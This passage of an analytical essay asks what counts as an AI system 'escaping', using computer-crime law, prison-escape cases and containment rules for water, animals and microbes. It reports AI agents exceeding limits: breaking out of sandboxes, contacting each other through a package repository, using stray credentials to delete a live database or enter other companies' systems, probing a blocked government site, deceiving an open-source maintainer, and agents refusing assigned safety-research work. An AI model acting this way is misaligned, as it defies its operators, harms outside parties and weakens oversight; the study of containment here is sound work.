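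### Hard cases

Sometimes a model can get out without defeating a barrier because someone has left access open. This happened with Anthropic's models and with Google's Gemini. In tests that Irregular ran in May, Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations from an environment that was supposed to be closed. Google told reporters that the model stopped in all three cases and had believed the sites were part of its test. Raftari classes this as a failure of configuration and scope, with no sign that the model broke through a properly sealed sandbox.

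Read strictly, the technical definition counts no escape here, because the environment enforced no rule against reaching the internet. It also has the odd result that the worse a company builds its tests, the fewer escapes it will have. Comparing *I* with *A* avoids this. The operators meant to keep the internet out of reach but didn't, so containment had failed before the model took its first step. "Breach" is an adequate word for that failure, while "escape" wrongly suggests that the model made the opening. The model may still have done something wrong once it had access.

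An unforeseen use of a permitted channel is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents had permission to fetch software from the package repository, and they also used it to leave messages for each other. If *I* is a list of machines, they crossed no boundary, because the repository is on the list. They did cross one if *I* is a list of uses, which would include fetching packages but not leaving messages. The second reading is better, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But operators cannot list every use of a shared service, and it is unclear what they intended for a use that nobody thought of.

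One solution is to include in *I* only what the operators have expressly allowed. This works for files and network connections, but less well for covert channels, because an agent can send a signal through the timing of permitted requests or through its choice between two acceptable phrasings. *AgenticOS* (2026), an operating system design for agents, tries only to narrow such channels and make them easier to monitor, on the grounds that no design can remove them all. If every such signal counted as an escape, escapes might be happening constantly without anyone being able to tell.

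Narrowing a channel also doesn't necessarily limit the harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) returns to Lampson's customer and assumes that the program and its owner can both reason about what information matters. Suppose the bill can carry only one bit, a yes or no. An ordinary program would not choose that bit for its importance, but a capable agent could use it to reveal whether the customer has a particular diagnosis, provided the agent at the other end would expect the bit to answer that question. Narrowing the channel still helps where the harm depends on leaking a lot of data, such as a customer database. So a technical definition that measures the size of a leak may not capture how serious it is.

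Another difficulty is that most systems have several barriers, one inside another. When an agent got out of its sandbox on 9 July, OpenAI's network controls at first kept it off the internet. If those controls had continued to hold, Singh and colleagues would presumably not call the event a breach, because no harm would have got out. Each barrier is meant to confine the agent to a different area, so an agent can be outside the sandbox and still inside the company's network. It therefore seems more useful to say which barrier the agent crossed than to say only that it escaped.

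The crossing of an inner barrier is worth recording even when the outer one holds, because it may be the only warning that the outer barrier is weaker than its operators think. If two barriers each fail in one run in 100 and the failures are independent, both will fail in about one run in 10,000. But if both barriers depend on the same piece of software, one flaw may open both, and the true figure could be close to one in 100. Raftari warns that layered defences offer little when they share a service or a credential. In July the agents used the same package repository to get round both their separation from one another and the network controls.

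Finally, an AI system can do harm through people who act on what it writes. The AI Security Institute described the pressure on the open-source maintainer as social engineering, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The institute's sandbox permitted the agent's messages as ordinary traffic. Even a model with no tools could persuade an employee to carry a file out of the building without any technical barrier failing.

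Earlier writers on containment considered this danger. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018) describes containment as controlling the interactions that pass in and out between an AI and humans, which would include persuasion. Influencing a person counts as escape only if the operators were relying on that person as a barrier. Otherwise, any chatbot that changed somebody's mind would have escaped. If a reviewer has to approve every outgoing file and the model deceives the reviewer, it has defeated part of its containment. The open-source maintainer also acted successfully as a barrier, but was protecting the project and had no role in containing the institute's agent.

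### Is a written instruction a boundary?

In April, PocketOS, which provides software to car rental firms, lost its live database and backups in nine seconds, according to its founder. A coding agent, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions not to touch the live system, but it found an access token that someone had created for another job and used it to delete the data.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, use the case to illustrate a test of whether an AI system had a real boundary. They are writing about insurance, where it matters what a company's system could do, what it did and whether a policy covers the loss. Under their test, a prompt or a written policy may describe a boundary, but it does not create one if the system can still act against it. They score the boundary from 0 to 3:

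| Score | What the company had in place |
|---|---|
| 0 | No enforceable boundary; this includes rules that exist only in a prompt or a policy |
| 1 | Some controls, but incomplete, possible to bypass or hard to verify |
| 2 | Working controls that the company monitors and has built into the task |
| 3 | Controls under continuous monitoring, with detection of attempts to bypass them |

The company is scored separately on misuse by a legitimate user, misbehaviour by the model and manipulation by an outsider, and its overall score is the lowest of the three. A rule stated only in the prompt, like the one at PocketOS, scores 0. OpenAI's July sandbox would probably score 1, because it had technical controls and the agents bypassed them. Grading boundaries this way also avoids the problem that a perfectly enforced boundary could never be crossed.

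Leung and colleagues anticipate the objection that insurers often cover careless employees without asking for technical controls. They answer that an agent can act much faster than a person, may hold very broad access and lacks the personal accountability that restrains an employee. They also doubt human approval as a safeguard, citing Anthropic's finding that users of its coding tool approved most of the agent's requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Raftari similarly concludes that instructions, however useful otherwise, "cannot serve as the enforcement boundary".

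One objection to counting only technical boundaries is that it excuses systems that ignore what people tell them. AFP's *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, which evaluates new AI models. He said that OpenAI's models understood that the company didn't want them to break out and hack somebody, "but they did it anyway". For Ladish the disobedience is the alarming part, and it would be just as alarming if the sandbox had been easy to break out of. The definition also creates a bad incentive, because a company that gives its agents strict instructions but no technical barriers can truthfully report that none of them has ever escaped.

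The reply is right about the incentive, but it does not refute the insurance test, which is about whether the company had control of its system. A score of 0 is a criticism of the company and does not measure how badly the agent behaved. Raftari describes an agent that is online but has been told it is offline as facing "both an alignment test and a control failure". An incident report should record both because they have different remedies. A company can build a missing barrier, but an agent that disregards a clear prohibition may do so again wherever the next barrier is weak.

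What the agents were told also matters. PocketOS's agent was given a prohibition, which it could disobey. Anthropic's models were told, falsely, that they had no internet access. A model can notice that such a statement is false, but it cannot disobey it. The institute's agents were told nothing about leaving outsiders alone.

An instruction therefore does not change *A*, but it is good evidence of *I*. A log alone would not show this. The log of the PocketOS deletion, for example, would contain a valid token and a command that the hosting company's system accepted, and nothing in it would look like a crossing.

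## Is an escape the use of access that was not permitted?

Under the permission definition, an AI system escapes when it does something without permission from anyone entitled to give it, whether or not a barrier stood in the way. The deletion at PocketOS counts as an escape under this definition because the agent had no permission to delete anything on the live system, even though the token worked. The definition also covers Anthropic's models, which used a connection that somebody had left open, and the AI Security Institute's agents.

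It is often hard to tell whether access was permitted, because people rarely spell out everything they permit. Lawyers have argued about this for about forty years, since computer-crime statutes generally forbid "unauthorized" access and often don't explain what makes access authorized. Their arguments are useful here, even though this section is not about criminal guilt, because courts and scholars have had to work out what permission to use a computer consists of.

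### Gates up or down

The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), the law professor Orin Kerr points out that the Act does not define the first phrase and defines the second circularly.

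The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He used his own login and was entitled to look up licence plates, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding his authorized access, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three. It held that a person exceeds authorized access by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, and that his reasons for looking at material he is otherwise free to open do not matter.

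The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. A person either can or cannot enter a computer system and, once inside, either can or cannot enter a particular part of it. If an employee has access to Folder Y but not to Folder X, he exceeds his access by opening X but not by opening Y, whatever his reasons.

The government had argued that the circumstances should count too. The majority replied that this would make criminals of employees who read the news on a work computer, and perhaps of people who embellish their online-dating profiles. It added that guilt would depend on how an employer worded its policy. On the government's reading, Van Buren would have committed a crime if his police department forbade using the database for private purposes, but not if it forbade using information from the database for private purposes.

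In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be a technical limit or can also be a limit in a contract or policy. The next footnote connects the gate with authentication, which means checking that a user's credentials entitle them to enter, and Lawfare takes this as a sign that the test may depend on authentication. EFF, a digital rights group, infers from a later passage that clever drafting will not easily turn terms of service into limits on access enforced by criminal law.

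How the test would treat PocketOS depends on this open question. If only technical limits count, the token gave the agent access to the live system, and the deletion, like Van Buren's search, was a forbidden use of access it already had. If written rules count, the agent did not have permitted access, because it had been instructed to keep away from that system. A purely technical reading of *Van Buren* therefore amounts to defining escape as crossing a barrier, and it shares that definition's weakness of ignoring what the agent had been told.

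### Consent from someone entitled to give it

Under section 17(5) of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access and does not have consent from anyone who is. Access includes copying, using, altering and erasing, so consent to read a file may not cover erasing it. Section 17(8) sets a similar test for other acts done to a computer, and neither test mentions a barrier. For those other acts, consent must come from someone who has responsibility for the computer and is entitled to decide whether the act may be done.

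The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied section 17(5) strictly in a 1999 extradition case, summarised in SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999). A credit analyst at American Express had authority to open the records of customers who owed the company money. The system also let her open accounts she had not been assigned. She opened them and passed on information that her accomplices used to forge credit cards. The lower court, following an earlier decision, had treated authority to access some data as authority to access other data of the same kind. The Lords held that she needed authority to access the particular data she opened.

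On a technical reading of *Van Buren*, the analyst's access would count as authorized because the system allowed it. Under section 17(5), what the system allowed her to do made no difference. An agent whose credentials reach further than its task is in much the same position as the analyst. This is often the case because issuing one broad credential is less work than issuing many narrow ones.

### Code or words

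Scholars disagree about whether permission should depend mainly on a computer's technical controls or on a broader understanding of what its owner allows. New York's trespass statute forbids people to enter premises "unlawfully" and barely explains the word, but Kerr argues that this causes little trouble because people share social norms about when they may enter a building. He argues that the norms for online access are still unsettled, so courts should choose sensible rules and let norms develop around them.

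He recommends a largely technical rule, under which anyone may visit a website unless doing so means bypassing an authentication gate, such as a password login. He regards a hidden web address or a block on a visitor's IP address as a speed bump, which people may get around. His reasons are partly practical, since people need a clear line when breaking computer-crime law can lead to prison.

Grimmelmann (2016) objects in *Consenting to Computer Use* that no type of conduct is unauthorized in itself. Wiping a company's hard drive is vandalism when a prankster does it, but ordinary work when the company's IT contractor does it. Authorization depends on the owner's consent, which can be expressed through words, software or both. Without any expression of consent, the default is no permission, so strangers may not read the email on a laptop left open in a café. Putting a weather website online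 does express consent for the public to use it.

On this view, consent depends on how a reasonable user who knew what the actual user knew would understand the owner's words and conduct, not on her private wishes. Conduct can also outweigh words. Grimmelmann imagines a website about model cars whose terms exclude anyone under 18. For five years, the owner knowingly lets tens of thousands of children sign up with their true ages. She has consented to their use of the site despite her terms.

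This approach helps with OpenAI's package repository, which was hard to classify under the technical definition. A reasonable user would have understood that the repository was for fetching software, so leaving messages there went beyond what OpenAI had permitted, even if no list of forbidden uses mentioned it. The messages had been appearing since May, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what was happening, so the delay doesn't show that OpenAI had accepted the practice in the way the owner of the model-car site had. OpenAI made its objection fairly plain when it blocked the routes in July.

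Kerr and Grimmelmann would often agree about agents. Neither would accept that the agents that found other people's Hugging Face logins in public view had permission to use them. Kerr treats someone who uses a password for their own purposes like someone who stole it. Grimmelmann argues that leaving a password where others can see it doesn't invite them to use it, just as leaving a laptop open doesn't invite them to use the laptop.

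Kerr and Grimmelmann might well disagree about a smaller case that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe. An agent was trying to download a dataset from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, when a security service blocked it. Within minutes it tried and failed to exploit a weakness in the agency's website. It then downloaded the same file, which was public, from another of the agency's servers. No login protected that copy, so Kerr's rule would probably allow the download, though not necessarily the attempted attack. Grimmelmann would have to ask how a reasonable user would understand the block, which they might take as a refusal or as a clumsy filter in front of something the agency wanted people to have.

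Much of the disagreement is about punishment. Grimmelmann distinguishes factual consent, what the owner has expressed, from legal consent, what a court decides to treat as consent. He thinks Kerr conflates them. Kerr could accept that terms of service are evidence of what an owner allows and still argue that nobody should go to prison for ignoring them.

This makes Grimmelmann's account the better basis for a definition of escape. Calling something an escape in an incident report carries no criminal penalty, so the main reason for disregarding written rules is much weaker. It still has some force because, as Grimmelmann warns, an owner can write absurdly broad rules or object only after the event.

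### Who can permit what

A developer can permit access only to its own network, however clear its instructions are. One of Grimmelmann's examples is based on the case of Robert Morris, who was convicted after he released a self-copying program that installed itself on other people's computers. If a computer's owner had hired him to test its security by trying to install such a program, he would have had permission, but only for her machine.

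Several people may control access to the same machine. A cloud provider owns its computers but may let customers decide who can use the websites they run on them. So when OpenAI's agents took over an application hosted by Modal, the customer who ran it was one of the people whose permission they lacked. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but its account gave it no right to read other customers' private data.

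American courts have begun to consider what happens when one person permits an agent's access and another refuses it. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon objected, and in March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The court relied on *Power Ventures*, a 2016 case about a company that reached Facebook data with users' consent. Once Facebook told the company to stay away, the company needed permission from both the users and Facebook.

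In August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026). It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It expressly limited the ruling to the facts before it and added that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service, so Amazon's refusal may still bind the people who use the agent.

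The ruling may not apply widely. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that it depended on the agent working through a browser on the user's own computer, while more and more agents run on their provider's machines. He would look at whom the agent was acting for, and presume that an agent doing its user's task had the user's permission unless the provider was using the visit for its own purposes.

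Kerr proposes a similar test for shared passwords. In Reason's *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026), he illustrates it with an employee whose boss gave him a house key so that he could feed the pets. The employee later used the key to enter for a different reason, and a court held that this was trespass. Kerr also raises a question that the court did not have to address in *Van Buren*. Many shops ask customers to create an account mainly to track them or offer them deals, and it is unclear whether such a login closes off a private space.

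Under both tests, an agent can inherit only the permission its user has. OpenAI had no permission to enter Hugging Face's live systems, so it had none to pass on, and this would be equally true if it had ordered the attack. An agent's action on somebody else's computer therefore needs two permissions, one from whoever is running the agent and one from whoever controls the target:

| Action | Permission from whoever was running the agent | Permission from whoever controlled the target |
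|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacking their assigned test programs | Yes, through the named weakness | Yes, OpenAI was running the test |
| Perplexity's agent shopping on Amazon | Yes, the user asked for it | No, Amazon objected |
| Claude Mythos Preview posting about its breakout | No, nobody had asked for the posts | Probably, if the websites took posts from the public |
| The AI Security Institute's agent offering malicious code to an open-source project | Not expressly ruled out | No, the maintainer refused it |
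| PocketOS's agent deleting the database | No, its instructions forbade it | No, the data was PocketOS's own |
| OpenAI's agents entering Hugging Face's systems | No | No |

### Prohibitions, descriptions and silence

The people running an agent can leave the limits of its permission unclear in several ways, such as by giving it a description ("you have no internet access") that is easy to confuse with a prohibition ("do not use the internet"). *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's alert about the July incidents (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), says that Anthropic's models had been "instructed" that they had no internet access. The word "instructed" makes a mistaken statement of fact sound like an order.

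A false description can make an agent's permission seem wider than it is. Suppose a film crew tells a stunt driver that every car in the street is a prop, and he rams one that belongs to a resident. He has broken none of the crew's rules, but the resident never agreed to let him ram her car. If the crew had told him to stay away from cars beyond the cordon and he had hit hers there anyway, he would have wronged both the crew and the resident.

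Anthropic's models were in a position like the first driver's, because their prompt suggested that anything they could reach was part of the exercise. Lemieux and Abouzeid say the statement about internet access functioned like a permission in the models' reasoning traces. But the companies that the models attacked had not consented to the access. Under section 17(5), their lack of consent is enough to make the access unauthorised, and whether the intruder knew it was unauthorised is a separate element of the offence.

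But the false description doesn't fully explain Claude Opus 4.7's behavior. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the model recognized in its reasoning trace that the company was real, then treated its ability to reach the company's systems as authorization. Anthropic later found that the model attacked less often when there were signs it was not authorized.

It is often reasonable to infer that people may use what they can reach. People visit websites without asking because a site that anyone can open is normally meant for anyone to open. The inference fails when the owner has made something reachable by mistake. Grimmelmann mentions an Australian bank customer who had closed his account and found that a cash machine would still pay out. The customer argued that the machine had consented to his taking the money, and lost. Grimmelmann also observes that if being able to do something with software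 always counted as permission to do it, no use of a computer could be unauthorized.

Silence is harder to interpret than a false statement, because it can mean that the person in charge doesn't mind or never thought of the possibility. The AI Security Institute's silence about outsiders closely resembles a shopkeeper's silence in a nineteenth-century Alabama case that Grimmelmann discusses. The shopkeeper left a box of matches on the counter for customers to light their pipes. A man named Mitchum took the whole box, and the court upheld his conviction for larceny. The shopkeeper had put up no notice about taking the box, but nobody could reasonably have thought he was giving it away.

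In the same way, the institute's permission to download tools did not reasonably include permission to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code. That reading relies on common sense about what testers would want, which becomes less reliable as the task gets stranger, and the institute's agents were taking a hacking test that required them to break into computers. A written scope would have removed most of the doubt about what the institute allowed, but it could not have changed what the project's maintainers allowed.

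### Whose rule did the agent break?

Lemieux and Abouzeid include this dependence on different people in their definition. Drawing on criminology, they call an agent's conduct deviant when it departs from a rule held by a specified audience, which may be the user who set the task, the developer whose policy governs the model, or an outsider whose systems the agent touched. The rule can also be a safety constraint. Under this definition, a statement that an agent did something unauthorized is incomplete unless it identifies who held the rule. The definition applies whether or not the agent has a mind.

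They then record several properties separately, because one does not imply another:

- **Authorization** is whether the principal, meaning the party the agent was acting for, had allowed the action, had not allowed it or had left the matter unspecified.
- **Visibility** is who could see the action, and whether they could see it at the time or only afterwards.
- **Contestability** is whether an accountable human could see and overrule the action while it was happening.
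- **Scope** is whether the action stayed within the task's limits.
- **Harm** is recorded by where it fell, for instance on the principal or on an outsider.

The institute's case shows why it helps to separate whether conduct was permitted from whether it was visible, contestable or harmful. Its agents left notes on GitHub where anybody could read them, but this visible conduct was still outside the scope of the test. The maintainer could refuse the malicious code, but he couldn't contest what was really happening because he was dealing with invented people. The institute found no resulting harm, but that doesn't make the conduct permitted.

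Harm is also a poor guide to whether conduct was prohibited. In an Anthropic experiment, one agent declined to invent new ways for a model to misbehave and wrote its refusal in a notebook shared with later agents, which also declined. The researchers didn't notice for three days because their measurements looked normal. Lemieux and Abouzeid judge that this set back a safety project, but Anthropic neither condemned nor endorsed the refusal. Lemieux and Abouzeid list the attempt to attack the Australian agency's website as prohibited conduct, although it did no damage.

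The notebook case also shows that their category is much wider than escape. The agents departed from what the researchers wanted, but they didn't enter any system that was closed to them. An agent can break a rule by doing too little, and it would be odd to call that an escape.

The definition is least helpful when audiences disagree, since it identifies whose rule the agent broke but not whose rule should prevail. In the Perplexity case, the user wants the agent to shop and Amazon wants it to stay away, so following one's rule means breaking the other's. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge a related gap in their evidence, which is that the developer or the evaluator had judged the conduct in every case they examined, and nobody had asked the affected maintainer or the public. Their authorization category has a similar bias. The attack on the open-source project could count as "unspecified"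 because the institute had said nothing, even though the project's maintainers had plainly not agreed to it.

Section 17(5) suggests dealing with such disagreements by asking who is entitled to control the thing being used. The institute can decide what its agents may do with its own machines and accounts, and the maintainers can decide what goes into their project. Neither can give permission on the other's behalf. This settles the institute's case, but Perplexity's is less clear, because the user is entitled to use her own account and Amazon is entitled to run its own shop. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman sees no easy answer, because a website needs to be able to keep attackers out, but its owners will also claim more control than they should have.

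The permission definition needs a narrower rule about whose permission matters. If breaking any owner's rule counted as an escape, an agent that bought washing powder from a shop whose terms forbade AI agents would have escaped. The limit that contains an agent is normally set by whoever runs or tests it. An agent that reads a public weather page after being told to stay offline has got outside that limit, even if the website's owner has no objection. If a thief orders an agent to break into a bank's servers and it obeys, it has not escaped, although the bank has good reason to complain.

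## How did older law define escape and containment?

Courts and legislators have long had to decide when a prisoner, water in a reservoir, an animal or a laboratory microbe has escaped. They consider what a prisoner knew, because a prisoner can be punished for escaping. For water or a microbe, which can't be punished, they focus on the person who was keeping it.

### Prisoners

In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the US Supreme Court considered the case of four prisoners who crawled out of a window at the District of Columbia jail on 26 August 1976. They were caught between one and three and a half months later, and juries convicted them of escaping from federal custody. The statute did not define escape. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that courts and commentators generally took it to mean "absenting oneself from custody without permission".

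The men said they had been living with beatings, death threats and fires that the guards left to burn. A federal appeals court had ordered new trials because it held that the prosecution had to prove "an intent to avoid confinement", and that confinement meant only the normal aspects of imprisonment. Under that reading, a prisoner who left solely to get away from beatings might not have committed a crime.

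The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. Rehnquist used the Model Penal Code's hierarchy of mental states and concluded that the appeals court was in effect requiring purpose, the highest level. He reasoned that for most crimes it makes no difference whether a person wanted a result or merely knew it was practically certain. Purpose matters in a few narrow classes of crime, such as treason and attempt, and he found nothing in the wording or history of the escape statute to suggest that Congress had meant to add escape to them. The prosecution therefore had to show only that the prisoner knew his actions would take him out of physical confinement without permission. A prisoner who climbs out of a window knows this whether he wants to get away from the guards or to go home.

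The US Department of Justice's *"Escape From Custody" Define*, a page from a manual for prosecutors, summarizes this as a "voluntary departure" made with that knowledge. Under this definition, a prisoner has not escaped if kidnappers carry him out of his cell, and by analogy, a model has not escaped if a thief copies its weights.

The Court did not decide whether something less than knowledge would be enough to convict. Rehnquist foresaw a case in which an escapee did not know, but should have known, that he was going beyond his limits or had no permission to leave. He noted that the Model Penal Code's offence of escape extends to recklessness. In English law, too, a prisoner can be guilty if he was reckless about whether he was in custody, though he must have left intentionally. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, so they come close to the case Rehnquist left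 undecided, if a model can know anything in the relevant sense.

The prisoners also argued duress and necessity. Traditionally, duress meant that another person's threats had forced the defendant to break the law, and necessity meant that physical circumstances had made breaking it the lesser evil. In the Court's example, a man who destroys a dike can plead duress if somebody threatened to kill him unless he did it, and necessity if he did it to save more valuable property from flooding. Both defences fail if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative.

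A prisoner who flees a burning jail may well have a defence for leaving. But the Court held that escape is a continuing offence, which lasts as long as the prisoner stays away, so he must also offer evidence of a genuine effort to surrender once the danger has passed. None of the four prisoners offered enough evidence. The one who came closest testified that he had phoned the FBI three times, but he stayed at large for about two months after the last call. Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, objected that the danger had not passed, because surrendering meant returning to the same jail. He would have let a jury decide. His objection is strong on the facts, but it does not undermine the majority's point that an excuse for leaving does not automatically excuse staying away.

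Two of Anthropic's models differed in this respect. The internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. An incident report that recorded only the first crossing would make the two cases look the same.

A person can be in custody without being held behind walls, and can escape it without breaking through anything. In *Regina v Timmis*, an English case of 1976, the police told a driver who had failed a breath test that they were taking him into custody, then left him alone in a police car. He got out, spent about an hour in the pub across the road and later gave himself up at the police station. The court refused to dismiss the charge of escape.

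In English law, a person can escape only from custody that exists at the time, so being at large without permission is not always an escape. LCCSA's *R v David John Montgomery* (2007), a case note from a London solicitors' association, concerns a prisoner who did not come back from temporary release. He was not guilty of escape, because while on release he was neither in prison nor under the immediate control of prison staff. WLR Daily's *Regina v Iqbal (Shaid)* (2011) reports a similar ruling on people who get away from the police before being arrested.

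The AI Security Institute's agents, which abused their permitted internet access, were in some ways like prisoners on temporary release. A prisoner who burgles a house while on temporary release has committed a serious crime, but few people would call the burglary an escape.

Courts also considered the guards' conduct. *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) arose from a training exercise for young offenders on an island. Three officers had instructions to keep them under control but went to bed. The young offenders got away and damaged a yacht, and the House of Lords allowed its owners to sue over the officers' carelessness. The young offenders' intentions did not excuse the officers, who could have prevented the escape by following their instructions.

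### Dangerous things

In the best-known English case on escape, the defendants themselves were not careless. They owned a Lancashire mill and, in the early 1860s, had a reservoir built over disused mine shafts they did not know about. Their engineer and contractor noticed the filled-in shafts but did not take reasonable care over them. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine.

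In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held the mill owners liable and approved a rule that Mr Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below. Under that rule, a person who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". If it gets out, he must generally pay for the damage that naturally follows. Blackburn allowed an excuse where the escape was the neighbour's own fault, and perhaps where an act of God, such as an extraordinary storm, caused it.

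Under this rule, it still matters whether the owner knew of the danger, but not whether he knew the thing would escape. Blackburn described something that the owner "knows will be mischievous" on his neighbour's land. The mill owners knew that water from a reservoir could damage a mine, and not knowing that it would get out was no defence. Permission matters only indirectly. The mill owners were free to store water, but the neighbour had not agreed to receive it.

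The House of Lords had to define escape more precisely in *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd*, decided in 1946 and reported in 1947. Mrs Read was inspecting a munitions factory for the Ministry of Supply in August 1942 when a shell exploded, killing a man and injuring her and others. She did not allege negligence. According to Lloyd's Law Reports' *Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd* (1946), she argued that anyone who makes high-explosive shells is strictly liable for the harm the shells cause, whether the victim is on or off the premises.

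She lost because nothing had escaped from the factory. The Lords defined escape as passage from a place the defendant occupies or controls "to a place which is outside his occupation or control", and the blast had hurt her inside the factory. If the explosion had thrown debris through a neighbour's roof, that would have been an escape.

The Lords treated the rule as part of the law of nuisance, which protects people's use of their own land from interference by other occupiers. Mrs Read was seriously injured, but nothing had invaded any land of hers. The Lords rejected the idea that the rule's purpose is to make people pay for the dangers they create. If that were its purpose, the escape requirement would seem arbitrary, since a shell is as dangerous to an inspector as to a neighbour.

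Later judges narrowed the rule further. In *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), a council's water pipe had leaked undetected and washed away an embankment, leaving a gas main exposed. The House of Lords held that the council did not have to pay the £93,681 repair cost, because supplying water to a block of flats is an ordinary use of land and creates no exceptional danger. Lord Bingham would apply the rule only where the defendant recognised, or should have recognised, an exceptionally high risk of harm if something escaped, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be".

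Lord Hoffmann pointed out in the same case that a vandal's act is also a defence, so a reservoir owner may avoid liability when a stranger opens the sluice. Counsel could find no reported case since the Second World War in which a claim under the rule had succeeded. *Rylands* is therefore more useful for defining escape than for predicting who would have to pay after one.

### Animals

Traditional common law divides animals by whether their species is known to be dangerous. It presumes that anyone who keeps a tiger or a bear knows the species is dangerous, so the keeper is strictly liable even if that animal had always been gentle. The keeper of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only if he knew that the animal had a dangerous tendency, for instance because it had bitten someone before. Lawyers call this knowledge *scienter*. England has since replaced these rules with the Animals Act 1971,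 which keeps a similar division, and many American states have stricter rules for dog bites.

The animal's state of mind doesn't affect this liability. A keeper who knows that his dog knocks people down in play cannot defend himself by showing the dog was only being friendly. The keeper can be liable even if the animal never escaped. The cases cited in *Read v J Lyons and Co Ltd* include one from 1858 in which a bear injured someone while chained on its owner's premises. The chain and the property boundary matter much less than under *Rylands*, because the bear is dangerous to anyone within its reach.

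Cattle are not especially dangerous, but their owner was traditionally liable when they strayed onto a neighbour's land and ate his corn, however careful he had been. This liability depended on the animal crossing a boundary, but only part of the animal had to cross. In *Ellis v Loftus Iron Company* (1874), a horse bit and kicked a neighbour's mare through a wire fence. The court held its owner liable because the horse's mouth and feet had crossed the boundary.

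For an AI company, the closest equivalent to a dog's first bite would be an earlier incident, such as the misuse of the package repository that OpenAI had tried to stop before the break-in at Hugging Face. By analogy with animal law, what OpenAI's staff had learned from that earlier incident would matter more than what the agents were trying to do.

### Laboratory organisms

Biologists work under rules that define containment in advance. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work for which a laboratory uses specific measures to limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment. The laboratory must assess the risk and place the work in one of four classes, from negligible to high risk, each with its own level of containment. If it is unsure which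 class applies, it must normally use the stricter one. It must also review its measures periodically, and immediately if they are no longer adequate. An authority must consent to work in the two highest-risk classes before it begins.

The directive uses the term "accident" rather than "escape", and defines it as an incident involving a "significant and unintended release" that could present an immediate or delayed hazard to health or the environment. An incident can meet this definition even if no one has fallen ill. "Unintended" refers to the laboratory's intention, so a microbe may cause an accident whether it leaves on a technician's sleeve or through a cracked wall.

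After an accident, the laboratory must immediately tell the authorities what happened, which organisms got out and in what quantities, and what it has done in response. It must also supply any information they need to assess the effects. National governments pass the details to the European Commission, which keeps a register of accidents and their causes. A different directive applies to deliberate releases, such as field trials.

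American rules on select agents, which are particularly dangerous pathogens and toxins, set the reporting threshold closer to the organism. Under the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a laboratory must report a release that causes occupational exposure or that gets outside the containment area's "primary barriers", the innermost ones, such as a sealed cabinet. A spill from the cabinet onto the laboratory floor can therefore be reportable even if the room remains sealed. eCFR, the US government's online collection of regulations, defines occupational exposure to include getting the agent on the skin or in the eyes and breathing it in. The corresponding rule for plant pathogens, reproduced by FindLaw, also covers releases outside the primary barriers but omits occupational exposure.

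Such a low threshold produces many reports. The Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* cites 273 reports of releases in that year. The number mostly reflects how early laboratories have to report, rather than how many outbreaks occurred. The American rules have separate categories for theft and loss, so a stolen vial is not counted as a release.

### Software that acts from where it runs

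None of these definitions was written for something that can act in another building without going there. OpenAI's weights stayed on its own machines in July, so under a literal requirement of "leaving physical confinement", there was no escape. The horse in *Ellis* is a better comparison than a prisoner who physically leaves, because it stayed in its field and did its damage on the other side of the fence.

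We can adapt the definition in *Read* by asking what passed from systems the company controlled to systems it did not. In July, commands passed into Hugging Face's servers and private data came back. When agents took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research environment on 19 July, the event was more like the explosion in the factory, because it was serious but stayed inside the company's systems. An agent that got out of its sandbox but stayed within those systems would not have escaped either. Under a rule modelled on the American laboratory regulations, both events could still be reportable, because the agents had got past an inner barrier. It is consistent to use the outer boundary to define escape and an inner one to decide when somebody must report an event.

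Control over computers is harder to map than control over land. *Read* concerned a factory with a single occupier, but several parties may control access to one machine, as with the application hosted by Modal. The boundary then runs between accounts and permissions on that machine, and an agent can cross it without any data leaving the building.

The duty to return also has to be adapted for AI systems. A running agent has no cell, and returning to its sandbox would do little for a company whose passwords it had already copied. The nearest equivalent is to stop and tell the people in charge, which Raftari's proposed test of a misconfigured environment would reward. But if a model copied its weights to an outside server, the developer would still have the original, and the copy could be copied again. In this respect the copy would be more like a microbe, which the EU directive warns may reproduce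 and spread across borders, than a prisoner whom the police can bring back.

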